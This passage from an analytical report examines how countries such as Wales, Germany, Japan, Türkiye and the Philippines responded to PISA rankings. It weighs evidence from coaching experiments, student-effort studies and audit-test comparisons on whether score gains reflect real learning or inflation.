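In the 2009 round, Wales scored below England, Scotland and Northern Ireland in all three subjects. Leighton Andrews, the Welsh education minister, responded in February 2011 with a 20-point plan and a promise that Wales would be among the top 20 school systems in PISA by 2015. In 2014 the Welsh government replaced the ranking target with a target score of 500 points in each subject by the 2021 round.

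The Welsh government also introduced yearly reading and numeracy tests for pupils aged 7 to 14 in 2013, and gave teachers a guide to using PISA questions in lessons. In 2015 schools began teaching a new numeracy GCSE, with more problems from everyday life, alongside the mathematics GCSE. None of this brought the scores near the target. In the 2021 round, which was delayed to 2022, Wales scored 466 in mathematics, 466 in reading and 473 in science, compared with 468, 480 and 491 in 2012.

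The pandemic may explain much of the fall, but Wales had not reached 500 in any subject in 2018 either. Its scores did not rise sharply despite a public target, ministers who cared about it and an exam closer to PISA's style. The Welsh case therefore supports the premises that rankings create an incentive and that the incentive changes preparation, but it provides no evidence that such preparation reliably raises scores.

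The United Arab Emirates set a similar target in its National Agenda, a list of goals for 2021 that included ranking in the top 20 in PISA and the top 15 in TIMSS. In Dubai, where most pupils attend private schools, the regulator passed the target on to schools by requiring them to track their progress towards it with outside tests, and inspectors reported on the results. An Emirati private school could therefore suffer for performing poorly on PISA-type tests, which is rare elsewhere.

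The Emirates nonetheless missed the target by a wide margin. Between 2012 and 2022, the national average fell from 448 to 432 in science and from 442 to 417 in reading. But *PH improves rank in int'l education assessment* (Gregorio, 2026) lists the Emirates with Türkiye and the Philippines among the countries whose results changed most between 2022 and 2025. The target was more than ten years old by then, so it is a poor explanation for a sudden change.

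Malaysia's Education Blueprint for 2013 to 2025 aimed for the top third of countries in PISA and TIMSS within 15 years. It also promised to change the national exams so that by 2016 at least half of the questions in the main school-leaving exam would test higher-order thinking. In science, Malaysia was still far from the top third in 2025.

### Curricula and exams in PISA's style

Germany made broad reforms after PISA. Its 16 states run their own schools, and until then they had no common standards for what students should be able to do. In the first results, published by the OECD in December 2001, Germany scored 484 in reading against an average of 500. That month, the states' education ministers agreed on seven areas for action, including language teaching before school, support for immigrants' children and all-day schooling. The federal government later offered the states €4 billion to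 build and expand all-day schools.

In 2003 and 2004 the ministers adopted national education standards, and they founded an institute in Berlin to develop them and test whether students met them. The mathematics standards list six general competencies, such as modelling, arguing and solving problems, which all have close counterparts in PISA's 2003 mathematics framework. This is alignment in Koretz's sense, while the language teaching and longer school day are more teaching. Germany made both kinds of change at once, so we cannot separate their effects in its later results. It scored 503 in mathematics in 2003, 514 in 2012 and 475 in 2022.

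Japan's PISA reading score fell from 522 in 2000 to 498 in 2003, and the education ministry responded in December 2005 with a programme to improve what it called PISA-type reading. The ministry asked schools to have pupils interpret charts and diagrams as well as prose, and give reasons for their opinions of a text. In 2007 it introduced a national test in Japanese and mathematics for pupils in the last year of primary school and of lower secondary school. Each subject had an A paper on knowledge and a B paper on applying it, and the B paper was much like PISA.

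The ministry then published a new curriculum in 2008 that added about 10% to lesson time in the main subjects. Japan's reading score recovered to 520 in 2009 and 538 in 2012. The new curriculum cannot explain the 2009 gain, because lower secondary schools did not adopt it in full until 2012. The reading programme and the B paper came early enough to have helped, but the anxiety about standards that led to them could also have helped to raise scores.

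In 2018 Türkiye changed its highest-stakes exam for students by introducing a new entrance exam for selective upper secondary schools. About a million students, aged around 14, took it that June. Many questions have long introductions, tables or everyday settings, and students must work out which facts they need. The education ministry publishes sample questions, and commercial publishers sell books of what Turkish teachers call "new-generation" questions. Students preparing for this exam practise tasks like PISA's a year or two before they might sit PISA, and they have much more reason to try hard than they would for PISA.

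The new exam cannot explain Türkiye's best-known PISA gain, a rise in science from 425 in 2015 to 468 in 2018, because students sat the 2018 PISA test before anyone had taken the new exam. Students who had taken it first sat PISA in 2022, when science scores were 8 points higher than in 2018, mathematics 1 point lower and reading 10 points lower. TIMSS provides a separate check on whether the earlier gain was real.

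### The Philippines prepares for 2025

The Philippines has the fullest record of direct preparation for PISA. In 2022 it scored 355 in mathematics, 356 in science and 347 in reading, ranking near the bottom in each. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. told the Department of Education (DepEd) to improve the results, and Senator Win Gatchalian, who chaired the Senate's committee on basic education, wanted funding for the effort. In the Senate's *Gatchalian eyes funding for PISA 2025 preparations* (2024), he said he had learned from expert witnesses that preparing schools was one of the best ways to raise the scores.

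In September 2024, Philippine education undersecretary Gina Gonong told senators about a special programme for grades 7 to 10 in science, the main subject of the 2025 test. Carigma, in *DepEd gears up for PISA 2025 via special science program*, reports that teachers would gradually add PISA-like questions to lessons for 1.6 million students, and that the programme would then narrow to the 7,500 to 8,000 who would take the test. Carigma places the 1.6 million in 150 to 180 schools, which cannot be right because each school would then have about 10,000 of these students. According to GMA News' *Angara eyes computers, special classes for PISA 2025 takers*, 1.6 million was the number of 15-year-olds in public schools whom the OECD might select.

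Senator Nancy Binay objected that DepEd was preparing for the test instead of addressing the learning gaps PISA had revealed. Gonong replied that schools outside the sample would continue their regular lessons, and that students who were behind would get separate help with reading and arithmetic.

In *DepEd taps experts for better Pisa scores* (2024), a Philippine Daily Inquirer report, education secretary Sonny Angara compared PISA to a championship game. He complained that it was harder to prepare for than the bar exam, because old bar papers are available while the OECD keeps its questions secret and reuses some of them. DepEd had therefore asked experts to write new PISA-type questions. Once the OECD's contractor named the participating schools and students, DepEd planned to put the students in special classes with tutoring, computers and meals.

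Practice extended beyond those students. Jocelyn Andaya, DepEd's director for Metro Manila, said in October 2024 that teachers there were using PISA-like questions in daily lessons and training students to answer them. Sevillano's report for the state news agency, *DepEd* (2024), quotes her as saying that other regions were doing the same.

DepEd published its own account, *Accountability and Advancement* (2025), when testing ended. The contractor named 208 schools in December 2024 and the individual students in February 2025, and testing began in March. DepEd paid for laptops and internet connections where schools lacked them. It also tested teachers' subject knowledge, and a DepEd memo (2025) scheduled an online exam for English, science and mathematics teachers on 7 January. The selected students took part in "familiarization activities" on computer literacy, basic quantitative skills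 and critical thinking. The account does not mention the special science programme or whether the tutoring classes took place.

Angara's tutoring plan appears to conflict with the OECD's rule against formal training, and the "critical thinking" activities might too, depending on what students did in them. It is less clear whether using PISA-like questions in ordinary lessons across Manila breaks the rule, because the rule concerns students who are about to take the test.

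Extra help for the chosen students would also inflate the national score, even if it taught them real science. About 7,000 students were to represent 1.9 million. PISA can estimate a country's average from a small sample only if schools treat those students like everyone else. If DepEd tutored and fed only the 7,000, they would be better prepared than the students they represented.

### What could explain the Philippine gains

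The scores rose in all three subjects.

| Subject | 2018 | 2022 | 2025 | Change, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 357 | 356 | 373 | +17 |
| Mathematics | 353 | 355 | 371 | +16 |
| Reading | 340 | 347 | 367 | +20 |

DepEd has also publicised larger numbers. Newsbytes.PH's *PH posts gains in PISA reading, computational problem-solving* (2026) reports a 38-point reading gain over ten years, the largest of any country. The Philippines first took part in 2018, so this must be a projection. A rise of 27 points in seven years works out to about 38 in ten.

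Most of the rise came after 2022, in the round for which DepEd had prepared. The Senate of the Philippines noted in a press release that none of the changes between 2018 and 2022 was statistically significant. This timing is consistent with preparation having raised the scores. Angara encouraged the comparison between the two rounds, telling BusinessWorld that there had been no preparation in 2022 and that people were angry about it.

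If the special science programme had been the main cause of the gains, science should have improved most, but reading improved slightly more. The difference is too small to mean much, so it is safer to say that the three subjects rose together. Any broad cause could produce that, such as better teaching, more effort on the test day or practice with a computer. According to Angara, some students had never used a computer. Struggling with the mouse would lower a student's score in every subject.

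Angrist, Imam and Kaffenberger (2026) offer a more hopeful explanation in *Green shoots in global learning*. They describe how the Philippines, Cambodia and Zambia introduced or expanded structured lessons in basic skills, support for teachers and programmes for children who had fallen behind. All three countries then did better in PISA, although the paper notes that PISA results cannot show which of these efforts raised the scores.

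The remedial programmes may also have started too late or reached too few students to affect the PISA 2025 results much. The Philippine tutoring law dates from October 2024, five months before the test, and GMA News reported that Angara conceded its effects might not show in PISA 2025. Holiday learning camps began earlier, in 2023, but Gatchalian (2024) notes in *Resolution Directing the Appropriate Senate Committee to Conduct an Inquiry* that only 10% of the students who needed help attended. RTVM, the presidential broadcaster, presented a new national curriculum as another response to the low scores. In the 2024–25 school year, the curriculum covered only kindergarten and grades 1, 4 and 7, and few 15-year-olds are in grade 7.

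Neither explanation is strong on the present evidence. The remedial reforms had reached few of the students tested, and the selected students learned they would take the test only a few weeks beforehand. The PISA-type questions in ordinary lessons had more time to take effect and reached more students, but nobody has published figures on how many teachers used them. DepEd could narrow the possibilities by testing the same skills in 15-year-olds outside the 208 schools. If those students had improved as much as PISA suggests, special treatment of the sample could not be the main reason.

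Malaysia did something similar on a smaller scale. The Star's *Students being prepped for Pisa assessment* reports that in 2015 the education ministry gave PISA-style exercises to the 9,660 students involved in that year's test, 42 from each of 230 schools, and trained their teachers. The scores cannot show whether the exercises worked, because the OECD left Malaysia out of its main comparisons after too few of the originally selected schools took part.

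### How common such reforms are

Countries that reacted to PISA attract attention for that reason, so they are a poor guide to what governments usually do. Surveys cover more countries, but most ask people for their impressions. In an OECD working paper, *The Policy Impact of PISA*, Breakspear (2012) concluded that PISA had influenced policy reform in most participating countries and economies, based on answers from countries' representatives to PISA's governing board. These officials know their ministries well, but they help to run PISA and have some reason to think it matters.

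The OECD evaluation surveyed a wider group and found that PISA had less influence on schools than on policymaking. For the 2003 round, 40% of respondents thought the results had been extremely or very influential in national policymaking, 30% in local policymaking and 17% in school practices and instruction. Among school principals, 59% said teachers made little or no use of PISA materials to improve their teaching.

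Hopkins, Pennock and Ritzen also sorted countries by PISA's influence on policy. Germany and Japan were in the high group, and Turkey and the United Kingdom were in the low one. This fits the policy records, since the Turkish exam and the Welsh target came later. But the sorting is rough, because it is based on the share of respondents in each country who saw strong influence, and a country needed only five questionnaires to be included.

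A government described as influenced by PISA may have used it to defend something it already wanted to do. Poland began to reorganise its secondary schools in 1999, before the first PISA test. In Hong Kong, several people told the evaluators that the results supported the direction of reforms already under way. *Examining the influence of international large-scale assessments on national education policies* (Fischman et al., 2019) reviewed earlier studies and surveyed policymakers, researchers and educators. It concluded that governments increasingly use international tests to legitimise reforms, and 38% of its respondents thought that national policymakers generally misused the tests.

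Gomendio is more sceptical that PISA changes policy. In their book *Dire Straits*, she and José Ignacio Wert, Spain's education minister from 2011 to 2015, say that international surveys have shaped the debate about education but have had little impact on reforms. Her example in the Education Next article is class size. PISA data suggest that smaller classes do not improve a country's results, and the OECD has advised governments to accept larger ones. Many governments kept reducing class sizes, which Gomendio attributes mainly to pressure from teachers' unions.

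Gomendio and Wert are not neutral, because they designed a Spanish reform that the next government reversed, and unions opposed much of what the two favour. Their argument also concerns whether governments follow the OECD's advice, not whether they teach to its test, and a government can ignore the OECD's advice on class size while still handing out practice questions.

Gomendio also points out that after almost two decades of PISA, scores in OECD countries had not improved overall. If many governments had found an effective way to inflate their scores, the average should have risen unless students' real abilities were falling at the same time. Although several countries joined in between, the OECD average in science has fallen by 18 points since 2006, which is hard to reconcile with widespread and successful teaching to PISA.

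Policy documents are good evidence of what a government intended and when. Their dates can also rule out a suspected cause, as they did for the Turkish exam. But the documents cannot establish how much classrooms changed. A circular with instructions to use PISA-type questions does not show that teachers used them, or what they stopped teaching to make room. An exam is stronger evidence than a circular because students and teachers have their own reasons to prepare for it. To find out more about what changed in classrooms, researchers would need lesson observations, teachers' records or samples of pupils' work.

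### The dispute over whether PISA does harm

In May 2014 more than 80 academics and educators published an open letter to Schleicher at the OECD. They argued that a ranking every three years pushed governments towards quick fixes, although lasting changes in education take decades, and that PISA drew attention away from things it does not measure, such as moral, civic and artistic development. They asked the OECD to skip the next round. Judging by Jerrim's data, they wrote near the peak of public interest in PISA.

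Others had already made the civic argument. Dingwall (2014) describes a collection of essays whose contributors feared that the economic value of highly trained students would come to matter more than schools' role in teaching independent thought and participation in public life.

Schleicher replied that there was no evidence that PISA had caused a shift to short-term fixes, and said it had given policymakers more opportunities to learn from each other. The OECD's broader defence is that PISA tests whether students can apply what they know to unfamiliar problems, so a country that teaches to the test is teaching something useful. In the example with 100 topics, this is equivalent to claiming that the tested topics account for most of what matters in the subject.

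The policy records partly support both the critics and the OECD. Germany's standards and all-day schools took years to introduce, so they don't fit the critics' description of quick fixes. The Philippine preparation fits it better, since DepEd made special plans for students whom the OECD would test within months. Japan's reading programme supports the OECD's argument that some PISA skills are worth teaching, because interpreting a chart and giving reasons for an opinion are useful outside the test.

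Yong Zhao, a Chinese-born education researcher who has worked mainly in the United States, argues in *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Dragon?* (2014) that China's high scores come from an old, authoritarian exam culture that discourages creativity, and that Western governments are wrong to envy those scores. He had earlier compared countries' PISA scores with surveys of entrepreneurship and found that people in high-scoring countries were less confident of their ability to start a business.

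That comparison is weak evidence of harm. People in East Asia may describe their abilities more modestly, and countries differ in many other ways that affect business. PISA is also an unlikely cause because, by Zhao's account, Chinese exam culture is centuries older. His warning applies more to countries that copy Chinese methods to improve their rank, and few of the reforms in Germany, Japan or Wales did that.

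Both sides would need to know what schools gave up. Japan added lesson time, so its pupils could practise PISA-type reading without losing as much other teaching. According to Gatchalian's resolution, the Philippine science programme would replace regular lessons. The resolution called for an inquiry into the proposed suspension of those lessons before it began.

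## Experiments: can students be coached for PISA?

When a ministry changes the curriculum in every school, nobody can observe how the same students would have scored under the old one. Researchers can better estimate the effect of preparation on a smaller scale, by preparing some students for a test and comparing them with similar students who weren't prepared. For PISA and similar tests, they have tried coaching, practice questions and cash payments.

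### Coaching and practice tests in Germany

The most direct evidence comes from *Coaching for the PISA test* (2007), by Brunner, Artelt, Krauss and Baumert. Coaching was already known to help students on tests that matter to them, such as entrance exams. In a German experiment, Brunner and colleagues tested whether it also helps on PISA, where a good score brings the student nothing. The experiment included 1,323 students, according to *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests* (Hao, Baird and colleagues, 2025), a review of 28 experiments including this one.

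The students attended either a Gymnasium, which prepares pupils for university, or a Hauptschule, the least academic type of secondary school. Brunner and colleagues studied reading and mathematics separately, testing students before and after the coaching. The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning that students were not randomly assigned to coaching, so the groups may have differed in ways that affected their progress.

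Taking a test before the coaching is also practice, so Brunner and colleagues estimated the effects of both the pretest and the coaching. They found that only the two together improved performance substantially.

Perhaps advice about a test is more useful to students who have already struggled with its questions. Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern across experiments. Preparation raised scores by an average of 0.69 standard deviations among students who had taken or prepared for the test before, and by 0.06 among those who had not. But the larger figure comes from only four studies, and many other studies did not report their students' experience.

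The German result suggests that a ministry would gain little from a few coaching sessions alone. To gain more, it would have to give the selected students a mock PISA test and then coach them, and the OECD's rules prohibit both. The Philippine plan to use PISA-type questions in lessons and tutor the selected students came closer to this combination than a new syllabus would.

### Courses for other tests

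Most of the 28 experiments in the review were on tests other than PISA. Twelve prepared students for college admission tests, such as the American SAT, and 11 for tests of English as a foreign language. On average, preparation raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. With a gain of that size, a randomly chosen student who had prepared would outscore a randomly chosen student who had not about 57% of the time.

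The PISA scale has a standard deviation of about 100 points, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is about 10 points. The table gives the main averages from Hao and colleagues.

| Type of result | Number of results | Average effect (standard deviations) | Approximate PISA points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All preparation, measured on the intended test | 87 | 0.26 | 26 |
| High-stakes tests | 67 | 0.30 | 30 |
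| Low-stakes tests | 20 | 0.16 | 16 |
| Broad teaching of knowledge or skills | 14 | −0.04 | −4 |
| Teaching in the tested area, without drilling | 26 | 0.33 | 33 |
| Drilling on the test's content and format | 47 | 0.32 | 32 |
| Any preparation, measured on a different test | 5 | 0.06 | 6 |

The figures in PISA points are probably too high, because students in one experiment usually vary less than a whole country's students do. If their standard deviation were 70 PISA points, an effect of 0.26 would equal about 18 points.

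The most relevant figure for PISA is the 16-point gain on low-stakes tests. That would be a large gain for a country, since only 21 points separated the systems ranked 8th and 21st in science in 2025. *Achievement Growth at the end of lower secondary school*, from IPN, a German institute for science and mathematics education, reports that German students gained an average of 25 points in mathematics and 21 in science over a school year. A gain of 16 points would be about two-thirds of a year's progress in mathematics, which is surprisingly large for a short course, so some of it would probably come from familiarity with the test.

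The low-stakes average is also uncertain, with a margin of error of about 24 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. Hao and colleagues write in their discussion that preparation had a significant effect on both high-stakes and low-stakes tests, but in their results the effect is significant only for high-stakes tests. The difference between the two averages isn't significant either. Students in these experiments also had to prepare whatever the stakes, whereas few teenagers would choose to revise for a test that doesn't benefit them.

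Preparation that stayed close to the test raised scores, but broad teaching did not. Courses that taught test-taking skills, such as guessing and eliminating wrong answers, had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.05 for the rest. This looks like coaching in Koretz's sense. An older review (Bangert-Drowns et al., 1983) found the largest effect, 0.66, for broad training, but that figure came from a single study.

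Students' results on a different test are a better check on whether they learned anything general. Four studies measured this. One tested whether a course for IELTS, an English exam, improved results on an Oxford placement test, and another tested whether training for SAT-type writing helped students write personal statements and letters of complaint. The average effect was 0.06 and not significant.

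If the other tests were good audit tests, score inflation would be 0.26 − 0.06 = 0.20 standard deviations, or about three-quarters of the gain. This estimate is very rough because the two averages come from different sets of studies, and the smaller average has a margin of error of about 0.16. Writing a letter of complaint also takes somewhat different skills from writing an SAT essay, so some of the difference may not be inflation.

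Practice helps most when students are tested on the same questions they practised. Hao and colleagues cite a 1984 review by Kulik, Kulik and Bangert-Drowns, in which practising on an identical test raised scores by 0.42 standard deviations and practising on a different version raised them by 0.23. Because PISA keeps its questions secret, countries can get only the smaller benefit unless questions leak.

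The effects also differ widely between courses. Hao and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.37. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of courses do nothing or lower the score.

### An extra hour of mathematics questions

The 2012 round of PISA contained a randomised trial of practice, although students did not know it. In 32 countries, students sat the usual two-hour paper test, and many then took a 40-minute test on a computer. PISA randomly assigned the paper booklets, which contained half an hour, an hour or an hour and a half of mathematics questions, with reading and science questions filling the rest of the time.

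All the students therefore had two hours to get used to PISA's style, and only the amount of mathematics differed. Researchers compared the results of 19,355 students whose computer test contained only new mathematics questions. An extra hour of mathematics in the paper test raised their scores by 2.3 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6. That is less than the three-point gap between Macao and Japan in the 2025 science ranking.

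Another 19,481 students took a computer test of general problem-solving that needed no particular school knowledge. An extra hour of mathematics practice made no significant difference to their scores, which suggests that practice improved students' mathematics rather than their test-taking. But the estimated effect was 1.0 point with a margin of 2.3, so an effect as large as the one in mathematics is possible.

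The researchers suggested that five more hours of practice, spread over time, might add about 10 points if each hour helped as much as the first. Their data give little support for that assumption. Compared with students who had half an hour of mathematics, those who had an hour scored 2.40 points higher and those who had an hour and a half scored 2.41 points higher. The last half-hour apparently added nothing, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a steady increase.

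The students never learned which of their answers were wrong, and a teacher who went through the questions with them would probably raise their scores more. The trial also provides little evidence about how familiarity with PISA's format affects scores, because every student was equally familiar with it. Boys gained 4.1 points from the extra hour and girls gained 0.3, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

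### Paying students to try

A student's score also depends on effort during the test, which a ministry cannot set the way an AI developer can set how much computation a model spends on a benchmark. Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Success in Education*, offered students in the United States and Shanghai money just before a mathematics test. It was too late to study, so any improvement had to come from trying harder. The Americans received $25 and lost a dollar for each question they got wrong or left blank, and the Shanghai students had a similar offer in renminbi.

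The money raised American scores substantially and made no difference in Shanghai. According to The Hechinger Report, the Shanghai students, paid or unpaid, got almost twice as many questions right as the paid Americans. The Shanghai students may already have been doing their best. They also had fewer wrong answers to correct, which would make any extra effort harder to detect.

According to the Fordham Institute's *When students take tests, are they actually trying?*, the experiment implied that the United States would rise from 36th to 19th in the world if its students tried as hard as the paid ones. In the 2012 mathematics ranking, the United States was 36th with 481 points and Australia was 19th with 504, so the rise corresponds to a gain of about 23 points. Shanghai scored 613, so greater effort would have moved the United States up 17 places but closed only about a sixth of its gap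 with Shanghai.

This estimate extends results from a few schools to a whole country, and it assumes that students elsewhere would not also try harder. Sally Sadoff, who co-wrote the paper, told The Hechinger Report that the gaps between countries reflect both ability and motivation, and that the team was not suggesting anyone throw out PISA.

### Signs of low effort in the computer records

Since 2015, most countries have taken PISA on computers, which record how long each student spends on each question. Akyol, Krishna and Wang (2018), in *Taking PISA Seriously*, used these records from the 2015 science test to look for students who were not trying. They counted students who answered too quickly to have read the question, left questions blank with plenty of time remaining, or gave up early (Sawchuk, 2018, *If Students Aren't Trying on International Tests*). The share of these students ranged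 from 14% in South Korea to 67% in Brazil, and was about 23% in the United States.

Akyol and colleagues then estimated how these students would have scored if they had tried. They replaced the results on questions a student had not taken seriously with predictions based on the student's other answers and those of students with similar ability. Suppose a student answers 30 of 35 questions seriously, gets 18 of them right and skips the other five. Counting the blanks as wrong gives a score of 51%. If the student would have got three of the five right, the score rises to 60%.

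Students may skip questions because they can't answer them, and a correction that mistakes this for low effort will be too large. Students skipped hard questions and questions without multiple-choice answers more often than easy ones, and weaker students showed more signs of low effort. If the student in the example would have got only one of the five skipped questions right, the corrected score would be 54%. The correction can also miss low effort, because the records don't show when a student spends a normal amount of time on each question while thinking about something else.

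PISA's scoring method makes some allowance for unanswered questions, but Akyol and colleagues estimate that it corrects only about half of the total bias.

How far a country's rank would move depends on whether students in other countries also start trying. *Low stakes PISA* (2018), a post on the New Zealand economics blog Offsetting Behaviour, reports that New Zealand, which ranked 17th in the comparison, would rise to 13th if students everywhere took the test seriously but fall to 26th if students everywhere except New Zealand did. Portugal would rise from 31st to 19th or 16th, depending on the statistical model, if its own students made a full effort. Sweden would rise by up to 11 places and Norway by up to nine. Countries near the top and bottom of the ranking would mostly stay where they were, even some where many students were not trying.

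Miyako Ikeda, a senior analyst at the OECD, told Sawchuk that the changes would be much smaller if students in every country tried, and that many would be within the margin of error. She accepted that effort affects scores but denied that it affects relative rankings. Her denial goes too far, since SSTUWA, a teachers' union in Western Australia, cites an OECD report acknowledging that differences in effort affect both countries' results and their rankings. Ikeda's point about the margin of error is stronger, because several of the largest moves are in the crowded middle of the table.

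The computer records suggest that the United States would rise two to five places in science, while the payment experiment suggests a rise of 17 places in mathematics. The estimates differ in subject, year and the kind of effort they capture. Akyol and colleagues corrected only for lapses in effort that were visible in the records, while money may also have led students to check their work or persist with a hard question.

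Effort complicates the idea of score inflation. If students try harder than in the previous round, the new score measures what they know more accurately than the old one, but the gain between the two rounds overstates how much they have learned. A minister who announces that gain as an improvement in schooling is mistaken. A campaign to persuade the selected students that their country is relying on them could raise a national score without any teaching.

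Some people would keep the effect of effort in PISA scores. The Fordham Institute mentions European research in which measures of effort on PISA correlated with countries' economic growth. Persistence with a dull task may be useful in adult life, even though PISA is not designed to measure it.

### From a short course to years of schooling

The first difference between a curriculum reform and these trials is scale. Hao and colleagues give a 60-hour course, two hours a week for 30 weeks, as an example of long preparation. Four hours of mathematics a week for 38 weeks a year comes to 760 hours over five years. The review found no sign that courses with more hours had larger effects, but that finding concerns short courses, so we cannot extend it to a student's whole secondary education.

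Years of teaching can also build knowledge that a short course cannot. Students who have regularly interpreted data and explained their reasoning since age 10 may be better at both than students who start a month before the test. The small effects of practice in 2012 therefore do not show that Germany's standards or Japan's reading programme had small effects.

The downsides of a reform are just as hard to judge from a trial. An after-school course mostly adds to the time students spend learning, whereas a new syllabus usually takes time from something else. A trial that measures only PISA scores would miss that loss, and a test a few weeks after the course is too early to show whether students who skipped a topic struggle when they need it later.

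A government could measure both the gains and the losses from a new syllabus by introducing it in randomly chosen districts a few years before the rest. It would then need to give students in both groups a PISA-type test and a broader test that includes what the new syllabus dropped.

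## Comparisons with other tests: do PISA gains reflect learning?

Governments seldom introduce a new syllabus at random, so researchers usually have to check a score gain by comparing it with the gain on an audit test. The United States has the best data for this, because most states run their own tests and the federal government runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Like PISA, NAEP tests samples of students, gives each student only some of the questions, and has no consequences for students or their teachers. State test results, however, can determine whether a student graduates or a teacher gets a bonus.

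### Inflated scores in Kentucky, Texas and Chicago

Kentucky introduced the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS) in 1992, and rewarded or penalised schools by their results. Koretz and Sheila Barron compared KIRIS with NAEP in a 1998 RAND report, *The Validity of Gains in Scores*. Fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS in two years, while the NAEP score fell slightly. For *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996), Koretz, Barron and colleagues asked Kentucky teachers to explain the early gains in their schools. The teachers gave far more credit to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

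In Texas, students had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate. The results also had consequences for schools and affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found that gains on TAAS were several times as large as gains on NAEP. Black and Hispanic students appeared to be catching up with white students on TAAS, but on NAEP the gaps had widened slightly.

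In 1996–97, Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students met national norms in reading on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, and requiring students in grades 3, 6 and 8 to pass the test to move up. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, compared Chicago with other Midwestern cities and found large gains on the Iowa test. Illinois also gave its own test, which didn't count towards promotion or probation. Chicago's scores on that test kept rising, but no faster than before the policy.

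The table gives the gains in standard deviations. The Chicago figures are gains beyond what Jacob would have expected without the policy.

| Students and subject | Period | Gain on the targeted test | Gain on the audit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, grade 4 reading | 1992–94 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Kentucky, grade 4 mathematics | 1992–96 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Texas, grade 4 reading | 1994–98 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
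| Chicago, mathematics | from 1997 | 0.35 | none |
| Chicago, reading | from 1997 | 0.25 | none |

The formula for score inflation gives 0.79 standard deviations for Kentucky's reading scores, which would be about 79 points on the PISA scale. The Chicago comparison is less exact because Jacob had Iowa test results up to 2000 but state test results only up to 1998.

Jacob also looked at which questions Chicago's students had improved on. The mathematics gains look like reallocation, because the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as computation, which the Iowa test emphasises, but by only 1.7 points on more complex ones such as estimation and word problems. In reading, the gains did not vary by type of question, but they were larger at the end of the test than at the start. The share of correct answers rose by 3.6 points in the first fifth of the test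 and 6.7 in the last fifth, which suggests that some of the gains came from effort, as students stopped giving up towards the end.

Klein and colleagues also ran their own audit in 20 Texas schools, giving about 2,000 fifth-graders three other tests a few weeks after TAAS. A school that did well on one of these three tests usually did well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But a school's average on TAAS mathematics was almost unrelated to its average on the other mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.02. The schools were all in one part of Texas, however, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from them.

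Inflated scores can accompany real learning. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP, well above the national gain. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how Klein's paper seemed to contradict another RAND team that had praised Texas for its NAEP results. Both teams could be right, since a state can improve while its own test exaggerates the improvement. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that Kentucky's fourth-graders also improved in NAEP reading between 1994 and 1998, and that the gain held up after a researcher allowed for the students whom the test had excluded.

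*Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that an expert committee found incentives for schools raised NAEP scores by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 53rd percentile.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, attributes score inflation to lax test security rather than high stakes, and argues that the evidence against high stakes is thin. Security in Texas was looser for TAAS than for NAEP, because teachers gave TAAS to their own students. But Jacob cites an estimate that cheating explained only an extremely small part of Chicago's gains, so poor security can't be the whole explanation there.

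Kentucky, Texas and Chicago attracted attention because their gains were so large, so score inflation there was probably higher than usual. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compares state tests across the country with NAEP between 2009 and 2024, excluding the pandemic years. On average, state scores rose by 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years, or about five PISA points. Some of that gap may reflect differences in what the tests cover.

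### PISA as the audit test

Outside the United States, researchers can use PISA to check score gains on a national exam, as they used NAEP to check gains on KIRIS. Mexico's ENLACE is a good example. The education ministry introduced it in 2006 as a yearly test for every pupil in several grades. The ministry published each school's results and later used them in deciding teachers' bonuses.

On ENLACE, the national test that Mexico's education ministry dropped in 2014, the share of primary pupils rated good or excellent in mathematics rose from 17.6% in 2006 to 44.3% in 2012. If the scores followed a bell curve and their spread stayed the same, the average rose by about 0.8 standard deviations. Over the same six years, Mexico's PISA score in mathematics rose from 406 to 413, less than 0.1 standard deviations. PISA's 15-year-olds had spent only part of primary school under ENLACE, so the difference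 between these gains overstates how much ENLACE scores were inflated, but it is still far too large to attribute to age alone.

A national score can also rise misleadingly without any teaching to the test. In England, the share of 11-year-olds reaching the expected level rose steeply between 1995 and 2000. Bolden and Tymms, in *Standards in Education*, cite independent data showing a much smaller improvement. They explain that examiners had matched each year's pass mark only to the previous year's, so a little leniency each time added up over five years.

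PISA is useful for checking other tests only as long as countries don't prepare for it. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for test designers, points out that evidence that a test works when little depends on it isn't enough once the stakes are high. Mexico's government, for example, set a PISA target for 2012, an average of 435 in reading and mathematics, and missed it by about 16 points. In countries with such targets, PISA gains also need to be checked against a separate audit test.

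### What a comparison with TIMSS can detect

The obvious test to compare with PISA is TIMSS, which has tested mathematics and science every four years since 1995. Its questions are closer to what schools teach than PISA's, which require students to apply what they know to everyday situations. A country that had drilled its students in PISA-type questions should therefore gain more in PISA than in TIMSS.

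A country could also gain more in PISA than in TIMSS without teaching to the test. TIMSS tests students in grades 4 and 8, whatever their age, while PISA tests 15-year-olds, whatever their grade. If a country stops making weak students repeat a year, more of its 15-year-olds will be in grade 10 instead of grade 9, and its PISA scores will rise because these students have covered more of the syllabus. Its grade 8 students will be younger on average and more of them will be struggling, so its TIMSS scores may fall. Aloisi and Tymms, in *PISA trends, social changes and education reforms*, describe such a shift towards higher grades in Germany and calculate that the country's PISA gains would have been smaller without it.

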